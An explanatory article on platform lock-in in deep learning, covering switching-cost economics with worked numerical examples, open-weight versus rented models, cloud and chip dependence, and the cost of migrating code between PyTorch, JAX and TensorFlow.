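# Platform lock-in in deep learning: how frameworks, pretrained models and cloud compute tie users to one vendor

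## What lock-in means and where it can arise in a deep-learning system

In deep learning, engineers train neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers, on examples until the networks can do a task such as translating text or answering questions. Few organisations build everything this takes. A company that wants a program to answer questions will usually take a trained network from an AI laboratory and run it with free software on chips rented by the hour from a cloud provider. Platform lock-in occurs when leaving one of these vendors would cost so much that the customer stays even though a rival's offer is better.

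A switching cost is the money, labour, time and quality a customer loses by changing vendor. Economists developed the idea long before deep learning. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain that switching costs arise when a customer has made an investment specific to the present seller, such as buying equipment or learning to use a product, and would have to make it again for a new one. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, reserves the word lock-in for switching costs so large that changing supplier is "virtually unthinkable", and gives the move from Windows to Linux as an example. But Farrell and Klemperer call lock-in "seldom absolute".

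The milder reading is more useful here because it defines lock-in by two quantities that a customer can try to estimate. Let B be the extra value of the rival's offer over the period the customer cares about, and S the switching cost. The customer is locked in when 0 < B < S. A price rise by the present vendor, or a much better product from the rival, increases B and can free the customer even if S does not change. A very large S does no harm as long as no rival has a better offer.

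Vendors have an interest in S. A teaching example from the Tuck School of Business supposes that changing telephone carriers costs a customer $100. The carrier can then charge that customer up to $99 more than its rivals do, in present value, without losing them. Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model adds the earlier competition to win the customer. Two identical firms sell to one buyer over two periods, with costs c₁ and c₂. In the second period, the firm that already has the buyer can charge just under c₂ + s, where s is the switching cost. Both firms anticipate this, so competition lowers the first-period price to c₁ − s. The buyer pays c₁ + c₂ in all, the same as without any switching cost. In practice, switching costs are seldom this harmless. Buyers purchase too much at the low price and too little at the high one, and new firms struggle to win customers away. The vendor can also benefit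 in ways other than price. In the formal model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a switching cost limits what a customer can do after finding a fault in an AI system, which weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent faults.

### Dependence, preference and sunk cost

A company that sends every question to one vendor's model depends on that vendor, so its service fails when the vendor's computers fail. But the company is not locked in if its engineers could switch to another model in an afternoon and get equally good answers.

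Preference is harder to distinguish from lock-in. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of language models through one interface, so that trying another model takes little work. In early 2025, demand for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up at $3 per million tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and did better on a coding benchmark, 72.9% against 60.4%. Fradkin leaves open whether the reason was quality that benchmarks miss, the brand, or closer integration with particular coding tools. Of these, only integration would clearly tie users to the vendor. Buyers who have tried and liked one product may also avoid an untried one, and Farrell and Klemperer point out that this looks much like a switching cost to an outside observer.

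Sunk cost is money that is gone whether the customer stays or leaves, so it has no place in the decision. If a team spent four months fitting its instructions to one model, those four months are sunk. If a new model would need two months of similar work, the two months are a switching cost. With hardware the line is easier to miss. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes a customer with a working cluster of Hopper chips, a generation of processors from Nvidia, who faces high switching costs in moving to Blackwell, the next generation. The price of the Hopper chips is sunk. But they still run, and staying costs little more than power, upkeep and the resale money forgone, whereas moving means buying new machines. The replacement price does belong in the sum. (Nvidia makes both generations, so the tie in this case is to a product rather than a vendor.)

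### One application from top to bottom

Suppose a company's staff use a service to ask questions about the company's contracts and manuals. The service finds the relevant pages, then uses a language model, a neural network trained on text, to write an answer from them.

The top layer is the application code, which the company usually owns. It displays the question box, checks who may read which document, searches the files and sends the passages it finds to the model. The search often relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent passages so that a computer can compare them.

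It also owns the prompts, the instructions sent to the model with every question: answer only from these passages, give the page number, and indicate when the answer is missing. Programmers work out the wording by trial and error on a particular model.

The model normally belongs to a laboratory such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or China's Moonshot AI. It consists of weights, the numbers the network learned in training. Some customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data.

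The framework, the layer below the model, is the software library in which engineers write and train the network. The best-known frameworks are PyTorch, which began at Meta, and TensorFlow and JAX, which began at Google. All three are open source, so anyone may use and change the code without charge. To run a finished model for many users at once, engineers generally add a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang, both of which are also open source.

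Frameworks and serving engines both rely on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular kind of chip. Chip makers write many of them, and serving-engine developers and AI laboratories write others. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that when Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published kernels for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the kernel work that vLLM's own developers had to do before their engine could run the model.

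The chip does the arithmetic. Nvidia, the main supplier, sells its processors together with CUDA, a proprietary programming platform. AMD and Google make competing chips. Finally, the company rents machines, storage and network capacity under a cloud contract. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market, according to World Commerce Review's *Big techs’ AI empire*.

### Holding a model's weights and renting the model

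The number of these layers the company has to deal with depends on how it gets the model. It can rent one through an API, the interface through which a program uses a service. The company's application then sends each prompt over the internet to the vendor's computers and receives the answer, and the company pays by the token. The vendor manages the frameworks, kernels and chips, but it also sets the price and decides when to withdraw the model.

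The company can also hold the weights itself, keeping the file of numbers on machines it controls. This requires an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, subject to the licence. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that the training data and source code may remain private.

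Once a company has downloaded Kimi K3, Moonshot AI cannot raise the price of that copy or switch it off. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes. The licence, on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lets a holder copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, with two conditions for large businesses. A firm that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, and a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Internal use is exempt from both conditions, so they would not normally apply to a service for the company's own staff.

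That independence requires a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, one user describes running the model on sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips. SGLang worked, but the version of vLLM made for Kimi K3 failed on those chips because of a memory fault while loading the weights. Taboga argues more broadly that most customers want a service, and that weights are only one part of it. Someone still has to supply the tools, the search system, the computing capacity and a contract that says who is liable when something goes wrong.

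A middle course between holding and renting a model is to rent an open-weight model from whichever host offers the best terms. Willison counted seven providers of Kimi K3 on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most charging the same as Moonshot AI. A customer can leave one of these hosts and keep using the model, but the hosts are not perfect substitutes. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares hosts on price, speed, the length of text they accept and their compatibility with existing code, but states that this comparison does not establish that their answers are equally good.

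### The ties that recur

Shapiro and Varian's *Information Rules* lists seven sources of lock-in. *Achieving Customer Lock-In* (Singh, 2000) presents them and explains how each changes over time. Much of the list also applies to deep learning.

Code written for one interface needs changes before it works with another. This ties users to a vendor less when rivals copy its interface. For instance, Moonshot AI's instructions for running Kimi K3 set up the serving engine to accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so an application built for OpenAI's models may need little more than a new address. The prompts in those requests may not transfer as easily.

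Data held in one place costs money to move or convert, and Singh expects this tie to grow as the collection grows. Switching vendors can also mean losing a discount that the customer hardly knew it had. Many API vendors keep a stored copy, or cache, of text they have already processed and charge far less when a customer sends the same text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports an experiment that sent an identical history of 200,000 tokens to a vendor that had cached it and to a new vendor that had not. The new vendor charged about 26 times as much. This was still 44% less than the old vendor charged for the same text without a cache, so the whole premium came from the cache, and the customer would pay it only until the new vendor had built one too.

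Skills also deepen with use. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional costs. An engineer who has learned JAX after PyTorch can return to PyTorch without learning it again, but a company that pays to move its files out of a cloud has to pay again to move them back.

Lock-in from a contract decreases as the contract nears its end, because the penalty for breaking it shrinks. A company that has committed to three years of spending with a cloud provider is far more locked in during the first month than during the last.

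The remaining tie is to complements, which are the libraries, tools and connections that make a product useful. Taboga's examples include coding agents that a firm has configured and built into its software pipeline, links to other companies' applications, and internal tests tuned to the behaviour of one model. Each may be cheap to replace, but a firm that leaves has to replace them all at about the same time.

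### Network effects and multihoming

A customer can reduce most of these ties on its own, but a network effect depends on what other people do. A product with a network effect becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) distinguishes direct network effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, in which hardware with more users attracts more and better software.

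Chips for deep learning have the indirect form. Developers write first for the chips that most of their users own, which gives the next buyer a reason to choose the same chips. In Dell's catalogue of models, the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists one compatible server, which uses Nvidia chips. The page for *Kimi K2.6*, an earlier and smaller Moonshot model, lists two servers with Nvidia chips and two with AMD's. Two catalogue pages are thin evidence, and Dell may well add servers to the Kimi K3 page. But the pages fit a pattern in which owners of less common chips wait longer for new models to run on them. No single customer can shorten that wait by being well organised.

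Multihoming means using two or more competing vendors at the same time. Fradkin found it in Cline and Roo Code, two popular programming assistants. In April 2025, both sent most of their requests on OpenRouter to a handful of models from rival laboratories, led by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The figures combine all users of each app, so some individuals may have used only one model.) A company that multihomes has already made much of the duplicate investment that a switch would require, so its S is small, but it must continuously maintain and test its prompts on two models.

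### Tied at one layer, free at another

An open-source licence removes the fee and gives users a copy that the owner cannot take away, but it does not remove other forms of lock-in. A program written in PyTorch needs rewriting before it runs in JAX, although both are free, and a free serving engine may run well only on the chips its developers had available.

Free components can also lead users to paid ones. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a firm that customises Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and pays for Alibaba Cloud's service to run it. The firm could run the model elsewhere, but if it switched to a different family of models, it would have to retrain its adapters, the small sets of extra weights that hold its customisation. Taboga sees the same logic in the history of open-source software, where a company that controls a bottleneck, such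 as the infrastructure or the customer relationship, gains when the products and services used with it become cheap.

Lock-in therefore has to be assessed layer by layer. If the company runs its document-answering service on Kimi K3 on its own machines, it is not subject to Moonshot AI's prices but may well be tied to Nvidia. Renting a proprietary model means the company need not care which chips run it, but its prompts and tests will be fitted to one vendor's product.

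Writers disagree about whether lock-in to an application is worse than lock-in to infrastructure. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm which writes its own software with AI tools trades the first for the second, and benefits because several providers offer comparable infrastructure and the firm keeps its code. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, objects in effect that firms may have less choice than this implies, since several competing models can depend on the same cloud or chip maker. Neither work measures switching costs. The argument for infrastructure is strongest where providers are interchangeable, and the trouble with Kimi K3 on slightly older Nvidia chips suggests that hardware for the largest models is not yet interchangeable. Deliberate efforts to avoid lock-in may also address only one layer of the system.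 *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, names vendor lock-in among the obstacles to owning more of one's AI system, and describes training across several clouds in response. This protects the developers against dependence on any single cloud provider, but if all the clouds rent out the same make of chip, the developers still depend on the chip maker as much as before.

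## Estimating what it would cost to leave a vendor

To find out whether it is locked in, a customer has to estimate the switching cost, S, and the value of the rival's better offer, B. To estimate S, it lists everything it would have to replace and prices each item. B is mostly the money it would save by switching, discounted because a dollar saved in three years is worth less than a dollar today.

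### Listing what would have to change

*Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) sorts a customer's dependencies into platform, data, model and expertise. For the company whose staff ask questions about contracts and manuals, the platform group contains the code that calls the vendor's API. The data group contains the stored documents and, if the vendor's model produced them, the embeddings. The model group contains prompts, fine-tuning and tests. Expertise covers the engineers' knowledge of the vendor's tools and the staff's sense of when to trust an answer, which Bright and colleagues expect to transfer poorly to a new system. In *Don't get locked up into avoiding lock-in* (2019), the software architect Gregor Hohpe also includes legal ties, such as a rule that data must stay in one country.

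The customer then estimates four costs for each item: the labour of replacing it, running the old and new services side by side, testing, and any loss of quality. A temporary loss of quality, such as a month of worse answers, counts towards S, but a permanent one recurs every month, so the customer should subtract it from the monthly saving.

Such a list can grow too long. In 2021 the US Department of Agriculture limited a tender for office software to Microsoft products, and a reseller of Google Workspace complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on disputes over federal purchases. GAO's *Westwind Computer Products, Inc* (2021) records the department's estimate that a change would take at least three years, or four while so many staff were working from home. The estimate included reinstalling the software on every server, which would take hundreds of technicians.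 The reseller replied that Google Workspace runs in a web browser on Google's own servers, so the department could keep Windows and leave its servers alone. GAO upheld the complaint because the department had not shown that rival products could not meet its needs, but it did not work out what a move would have cost. According to a study reported by FedScoop, the department paid $112 million more for Microsoft's software than Google's would have cost, because it believed that switching would cost even more. The public version of GAO's decision blacks out the value of the order, so it cannot be used to check that figure. A customer can guard against this mistake by drawing up the list for one particular rival and leaving out whatever that rival does not require.

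S should also exclude work that the customer will have to do anyway. For example, if the present vendor is about to withdraw a model, the customer must adjust and retest its prompts even if it stays and takes the successor, so only the extra work of moving to a rival counts towards S.

Economists often try to infer switching costs from customers' behaviour, but the results can be hard to believe. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal in which households behaved as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Part of that figure presumably reflects a preference for particular brands. An itemised estimate can also be wrong, but the customer can see where the errors might be.

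### A worked example

Suppose a firm pays its vendor $100,000 a month and a rival offers an equivalent service for $70,000. The firm's engineers estimate that the move would take $360,000 of labour, including testing. The firm would also run both services for two months, which adds $140,000 in payments to the rival. The switching cost, S, is therefore $500,000.

The move would save $30,000 a month, or $360,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, counting each year's saving at the end of the year, three years of savings are worth

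360,000/1.1 + 360,000/1.1² + 360,000/1.1³ ≈ $895,000.

The firm should leave, because it will be about $395,000 better off. But if it plans to replace the whole system after one year, the savings are worth only about $327,000 and it should stay. The break-even point is roughly a year and a half, so the most important number may be how long the firm will keep using the system, which neither vendor supplies.

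Over three years, the firm should leave even if labour costs twice the estimate. That answer is more sensitive to quality, since a permanent loss of quality worth a little over $13,000 a month would cancel the gain. The one-year answer is easier to reverse. If $200,000 of the labour were due anyway because the present vendor was retiring its model, S would fall to $300,000 and the firm should leave even for one year. The firm should also leave if a rival paid about $173,000 of the cost of the move.

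### How much more the present vendor can charge

The same figures give the largest premium that the present vendor, the incumbent, can charge before the firm does better by leaving. Let p be the rival's monthly price, m the incumbent's premium as a fraction of p, and A the present value of one dollar a month for as long as the firm needs the service. Staying costs the firm an extra m × p × A. It will stay as long as this is less than S, so the largest premium is

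m = S / (p × A).

If the firm looks three years ahead, A is about 29.8 and the premium m is 500,000 / (70,000 × 29.8), or about 24%, so the incumbent can charge up to about $86,750 a month. If the firm looks only one year ahead, A is about 10.9 and the premium is about 65%, which raises the limit to about $115,800 a month. The vendor can charge more when the horizon is short because the customer has less time to earn back the cost of moving.

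At $100,000, the incumbent charges 43% more than the rival, which is too much to keep a customer with a three-year horizon. It could keep the firm by cutting its price to just under $86,750, and the firm would gain about $395,000 without moving anything. A credible threat to leave can therefore be worth as much as leaving, and some buyers of computing power have saved money by threatening to switch chips.

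*Managing Lock-In* (Varian, 1998) advises buyers to bargain before they sign, and to convince the seller at that point that they will have high switching costs. A customer who will find it hard to leave is worth more to the seller, who can afford a bigger discount to win it. It advises them, after signing, to instead make it easier to leave by keeping a second source, keeping control of their data, and moving some parts of their business to another supplier.

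### Why the first price is low

Sellers discount the first purchase because they expect to earn the money back from captive customers. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) shows that sellers may be able to charge established customers as much as if they had agreed to fix prices. In the two-seller model in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988), the firm with established customers typically concentrates on them and leaves new buyers to its rival. A buyer not yet tied to a vendor should therefore expect a better offer from the one with fewer established customers.

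In *Switching Costs*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) calculate the discount in a market with many identical sellers. A new customer gets a sign-up discount equal to its switching cost, s. It then pays c + s × r/(1 + r) a month, where c is the monthly cost of serving it and r is the monthly interest rate. If c is $70,000, s is $500,000 and interest is 10% a year, the markup is only about $4,000 a month. This is far below the 24% ceiling because every rival in the model would pay the customer's whole switching cost. The ceiling applies when rivals offer a lower price but no help with the move.

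Whether an early discount makes up for higher prices later depends on how much of the later profit the vendor gives the customer in advance. In Farrell and Klemperer's two-period model, the vendor charges c₁ − s at first and c₂ + s later. If any vendor would spend $840,000 a year to serve the firm, then without switching costs the firm would pay $1,680,000 over two years, ignoring interest.

| Situation | First year | Second year | Total | Extra cost to the firm |
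|---|---|---|---|---|
| S is $500,000 and the discount matches it | $340,000 | $1,340,000 | $1,680,000 | none |
| S is $500,000, but vendors spend half the later profit on advertising and sales staff | $590,000 | $1,340,000 | $1,930,000 | $250,000 |
| S is $1,000,000 and the first price cannot go below zero | $0 | $1,840,000 | $1,840,000 | $160,000 |

If vendors spend the difference on advertising to compete with one another, the customer loses and the vendors gain nothing. If the price cannot fall below zero, the vendor keeps the difference as profit. Vendors have good reason not to go below zero because, as Farrell and Klemperer point out, very low introductory prices can attract people who will never buy at the full price.

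Low initial prices followed by high ones also distort what customers buy, as in Klemperer's example of a printer sold below cost with expensive ink. A firm that designs a service while tokens are nearly free could build in more use of the model than it can later afford. A vendor can also exploit locked-in customers by lowering quality, which a contract that fixes only the price does not prevent. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* gives a worked example, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, in which a fall in the switching-cost index from 9 to 1 lowers the probability of harm from an AI system from 37% to 27%.

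Customers also differ in how long they stay. Farrell and Klemperer describe a market that new sellers can enter freely. Each customer has a probability φ of still needing the product next year, and a dollar received next year is worth δ today. New customers pay c − φδs and established ones pay c + (1 − φδ)s. With φ at 0.8, interest at 10% and the costs used above, the firm would pay about $476,000 in its first year and $976,000 in each later one. Vendors break even on average, but a firm that renews at least four times pays back more than its first-year discount, which helps cover the discounts of customers who left early.

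Economists still dispute whether switching costs raise prices overall. Farrell and Klemperer think they usually do, partly because buyers who expect to be locked in are less sensitive to today's price. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, finds this effect even in the first period, because buyers know that the seller with the larger market share will charge more later, so a price cut that wins share makes the seller less attractive. Rhodes (2013) finds that switching costs can raise or lower long-run prices and are more likely to raise them in the short run.

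### Introductory prices in AI

AI vendors have made offers that closely resemble the first period of these models. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) announced a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per federal agency. The same month, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced a $1 offer from Anthropic for all three branches. A year later, FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers* (2026) reported that millions of employees had been using these tools and Google's Gemini under deals that were about to expire.

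The next contract does not look exploitative so far. GSA describes a 27-month agreement for OpenAI's models, expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, with a 50% discount and usage-based pricing. That is much more than $1, but nobody expected $1 to cover the cost. Agencies would show signs of lock-in if they kept paying OpenAI more than an equally good rival charged. With three vendors supplying federal staff at the same time, some agencies may have kept their switching costs low by using more than one.

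AI vendors have a further reason to set low early prices. In the two-period model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a customer who adapts a vendor's model can do so more cheaply next time, but only within that family of models. If this learning effect is weak, the vendor charges a high fee, publishes everything that helps customers adapt the model, and lets them leave when a rival appears. If it is stronger, the vendor keeps the fee high but publishes less, since published tools would also help customers adapt the rival's model. If it is very strong, the vendor lowers the fee so that customers will gain enough experience to stay. Customers should therefore find out how much of their experience would carry over to another model, because the more that does, the easier it is to leave.

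### Forced moves and the value of an exit

A customer may have to leave even if no rival makes a better offer, because a vendor can close down or withdraw a product. Suppose the firm needs the service for three more years, and each year there is a 10% chance that something forces it to move at a cost of $500,000. The expected cost, in today's money, is

0.1 × 500,000/1.1 + 0.09 × 500,000/1.1² + 0.081 × 500,000/1.1³ ≈ $113,000.

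The probabilities fall because the firm can be forced away from the same vendor only once. A hurried move might well cost 50% more, which would raise the figure to about $170,000. In a choice between two vendors, only the difference in risk matters, so the risk is no reason to move if the rival is as likely to disappear as the incumbent.

Being able to leave also has value for a customer that isn't forced out. Hohpe compares it to a financial option, the right to buy something later at an agreed price, called the strike price. Here the strike price is the switching cost, S, which is $500,000. Suppose that in a year the rival's offer will be worth either $800,000 or $200,000 to the firm, with equal odds. The firm will move only in the good case, when it gains $300,000, so its expected gain is $150,000, or about $136,000 today, even though the offer's average value only equals S. If preparation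 cut S to $200,000, the option would be worth about $273,000, so the firm could sensibly pay up to about $136,000 for the preparation.

If a firm leaves now and an even better vendor appears next year, it will have to pay to switch again, so it may be better to wait when prices are changing fast. In the three-year example, however, waiting a year would cost the firm about $327,000 in savings and gain it only about $45,000 from paying the $500,000 later. To justify waiting, it would need to expect a much better offer.

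### When to accept lock-in

Hohpe argues that many software architects spend too much on avoiding lock-in. If moving to another database or cloud would cost $50,000 and there is a 5% chance of ever wanting to, the expected cost is $2,500, and removing the switching cost altogether would almost certainly cost more. He notes that avoiding lock-in takes effort and money, rules out some of the vendor's features, adds complexity, and ties the customer to whatever product provides the independence. That independence is often incomplete. Terraform, a tool for setting up machines on several clouds, still needs scripts full of terms specific to each provider.

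The customer should therefore minimise its preparation spending plus the expected cost of a move. The table applies this to the 10% annual risk above, using invented figures for preparation.

| Preparation | Spent now | Cost of a later move | Expected cost of a forced move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 | $113,000 | $113,000 |
| A reusable test set and one place in the code for all calls to the model | $20,000 | $300,000 | $68,000 | $88,000 |
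| A second vendor's service, nearly ready to use | $150,000 | $50,000 | $11,000 | $161,000 |

A little preparation saves more than it costs, but near-complete independence costs more than doing nothing. Hohpe similarly recommends putting a cheap common layer between program and database and accepting the lock-in that remains. He advised one company that ran its software on a proprietary Amazon service to stay there, since it was unlikely to change clouds and its developers had more urgent work. He is also willing to accept a high switching cost for something no rival offers, if the customer has a real use for it.

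The argument is weaker for a customer that negotiates its own price. Multiplying the cost of a move by its probability leaves out the premium, which the customer pays every month even if it never moves. If the vendor charged as much as it could, cutting S from $500,000 to $50,000 would save the firm up to $450,000 over three years, well over the $150,000 cost of the second vendor in the table. Hohpe mentions that an easy exit helps in negotiations, but his $2,500 does not include that benefit. A small customer that pays a published price per token doesn't get it, because the vendor charges everyone the same price however prepared they are to leave.

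The estimate also depends on the odds of having to move. A 5% chance may be about right for a database that a firm expects to keep for decades. It is too low for a model rented through an API if the owner is likely to withdraw it within a few years, although the customer can often move to the same vendor's next model. An average is also a poor guide when a forced move could stop an organisation from working. Bright and colleagues report that since November 2025 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has required contractors to keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme. Such a rule will sometimes waste money by Hohpe's reckoning, but it may be reasonable for a weapons system that has to keep running when a supplier fails.

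## Choosing a deep-learning framework

PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are free, so their developers cannot raise the price for users who are locked in. Almost all the expense of switching frameworks is labour. Users who switch usually gain cheaper chips, a wider choice of published models, or a framework whose developers are less likely to abandon it.

A framework stores numbers in tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. A colour photograph, for example, is a tensor of height by width by three colours. The framework runs operations on tensors by calling the right kernels for the chip. During training, it also uses automatic differentiation to calculate how to change each weight.

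Suppose a model has a single weight, y = wx + b, where w = 3, b = 1 and the input x is 2. It outputs 7. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 4. The framework records the multiplication, addition and squaring as a graph that links each operation to those that supplied its inputs. It then works backwards through the graph, using the chain rule from calculus, to calculate the slope of the error, which is 2 × (7 − 5) × 2 = 8 for w and 4 for b. Subtracting a hundredth of each slope gives w = 2.92 and b = 0.96, and the error falls to 3.24. Training repeats this step many times, and in large models each step updates billions of weights.

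### Eager and compiled execution

In eager execution, the framework runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. A programmer can print intermediate results, and an error message points to the line that caused the error. But eager execution can be slow, because each operation writes its result to the chip's memory and the next has to read it back.

In compiled execution, the framework collects the operations into a graph. A compiler can then merge several of them into one kernel, so intermediate results stay on the processor. To collect the operations, JAX runs a function once with placeholders instead of numbers. A Python instruction such as "if the error is above 1, stop" fails at this stage, because a placeholder has no value to compare with 1. The programmer has to write the condition with a special JAX function instead.

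The frameworks have since borrowed from each other. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) recounts that Theano, an early framework, and TensorFlow 1 made programmers build the graph before training. PyTorch ran eagerly from the start, and TensorFlow 2 copied this. PyTorch 2 then added a compiler, torch.compile. If it reaches code it cannot record, it normally runs that part eagerly and then starts a new graph, whereas JAX stops with an error. A PyTorch program can therefore contain code that JAX does not accept, and its programmers may not find out until they try to move it to JAX.

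### The same layer in PyTorch and JAX

Both programs below create a layer with 32 inputs and 10 outputs, measure its error on some data and adjust its weights once. In PyTorch:

```python
layer = torch.nn.Linear(32, 10)
loss = ((layer(x) - target) ** 2).mean()
loss.backward()
with torch.no_grad():
    for p in layer.parameters():
        p -= 0.01 * p.grad
```

In JAX:

```python
def loss_fn(params, x, target):
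    y = x @ params["w"] + params["b"]
    return ((y - target) ** 2).mean()

key = jax.random.key(0)
params = {"w": 0.1 * jax.random.normal(key, (32, 10)),
          "b": jnp.zeros(10)}
grads = jax.grad(loss_fn)(params, x, target)
params = jax.tree.map(lambda p, g: p - 0.01 * g, params, grads)
```

The PyTorch layer is an object that holds its own weights. The call to `backward` stores the gradients in that object, and the last line changes the weights in place. The JAX function doesn't store the weights but receives them as an argument, and the last line creates a new set instead of changing the old one. JAX also needs an explicit key to generate the random starting values. PyTorch stores the weights as a 10 × 32 matrix and the JAX program stores them as 32 × 10, so anyone who copies trained weights from one to the other has to transpose them.

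Flax, a library for JAX, hides much of this. In Ericsson's *Framework-Agnostic Libraries are needed*, the Flax definition of such a layer looks almost the same as PyTorch's. The differences that cause trouble are often defaults, which do not appear in the code. *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (Liang, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) notes that PyTorch expects an image's colour channels before its height and width, while JAX expects them last. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a difference between TensorFlow and Flax in batch normalisation, an operation that rescales a layer's outputs. The operation adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the default is 0.001 in TensorFlow but 0.00001 in Flax. If a programmer overlooks this, the program still runs without errors,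 but the model gives slightly different answers.

### What ties a project to its framework

The model code is often a small part of the project. A checkpoint, the file that stores a model's weights, labels them with names and shapes that fit the original code. The training loop loads data, divides the work among chips and saves progress, usually through the framework's own tools. Nikolov and colleagues write that many of Google's TensorFlow models use custom operations written almost at the level of the hardware. These rarely have an equivalent in JAX, so engineers have to rebuild them.

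Other people's code can be a stronger tie to a framework. Many teams start from a published model, and Hugging Face's Transformers library supplies the code for a large share of these models. In December 2025, *Transformers v5* (2025) reported more than 400 model designs and 750,000 compatible checkpoints. The same release dropped support for TensorFlow and Flax, leaving only PyTorch. Hugging Face said it would work with JAX developers on compatibility, but a team that uses TensorFlow now has to convert new models itself or find versions that someone else has converted.

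Framework skills matter most in hiring. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) surveyed 92 engineers who use Hugging Face. Of these, 89% worked with PyTorch and 37% with TensorFlow, while JAX and all other frameworks together made up 20% of responses. A team that chooses JAX will probably need to train some recruits.

The best evidence of how much work a rewrite takes comes from Google, which is moving its own models from TensorFlow to JAX. Nikolov and colleagues estimate that moving thousands of models by hand would take hundreds of years of expert engineers' time. They timed the migration of two models, which took about 16 and 32 hours by hand, and about 2 and 5 hours when AI agents wrote the first version and an expert corrected it.

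Two models are too few for a reliable average, and they may be the same two the researchers used to derive the agents' instructions. Google's figures for manual work also differ widely. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes a typical migration as several months of an engineer's time, cut to a few weeks. The shorter times cover only the work needed to get a model that trains, before debugging and deployment, which probably explains much of the gap.

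Agents also make mistakes that are easy to miss. In *T2J-BENCH*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three hours to rewrite each of 63 PyTorch projects in JAX, including a program to convert the weights. The researchers ran the results on a machine without PyTorch so that agents could not pass by calling the original library. They scored each project from 0 to 1 on its structure, its numerical results and its behaviour in training or use. Their own JAX versions scored 0.980 on average and the best standard agent 0.676. That agent passed 93% of the structural checks but scored only 0.670 on numerical agreement, which means that much of its correctly structured code computed the wrong results. A tool that made an agent repeatedly compare its work with the original raised the best score to 0.723. A team that uses agents for a rewrite should therefore expect to spend more of its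 budget on testing than on writing code.

### How TensorFlow lost its lead

Frameworks have disappeared before. The University of Montreal ended major development of Theano in 2017. Facebook merged Caffe2, its successor to Berkeley's Caffe, into PyTorch in 2018. Preferred Networks, the Japanese company behind Chainer, moved its research to PyTorch at the end of 2019 and stopped adding features to Chainer. PyTorch had taken much of its style from Chainer, so Chainer users had less to learn when they switched.

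TensorFlow is the more surprising case because it had Google behind it and a large lead. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* reports that around 2019, about half of more than 1,300 respondents to a business survey used TensorFlow or scikit-learn, an older machine-learning library. A third used PyTorch or Keras, a simpler interface that then ran mainly on TensorFlow. Researchers were already leaving TensorFlow, and by 2022 more than 80% of the work submitted to major machine-learning conferences used PyTorch, according to Weights & Biases' *The PyTorch Foundation*.

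PyTorch was easier to debug, which mattered to people who changed their models every day. Google responded with TensorFlow 2, released in September 2019, which ran eagerly by default. Google provided a conversion script and a compatibility mode for older programs, but teams that wanted to use the new style had to rewrite much of their code. Since those teams faced a rewrite anyway, switching to PyTorch took less extra work than it would have before.

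Researchers could also leave TensorFlow without converting old code, since they start new projects all the time. Each new paper with PyTorch code gave the next researcher a reason to use PyTorch, and the network effect that had favoured TensorFlow began to work against it. Google also divided its attention by releasing JAX in 2018, which Nikolov and colleagues describe as the company's new standard, partly because it suits Google's own chips. It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed. But TensorFlow lost new projects much faster than old ones, and Google, with its thousands of production models, is still among the organisations most tied to it.

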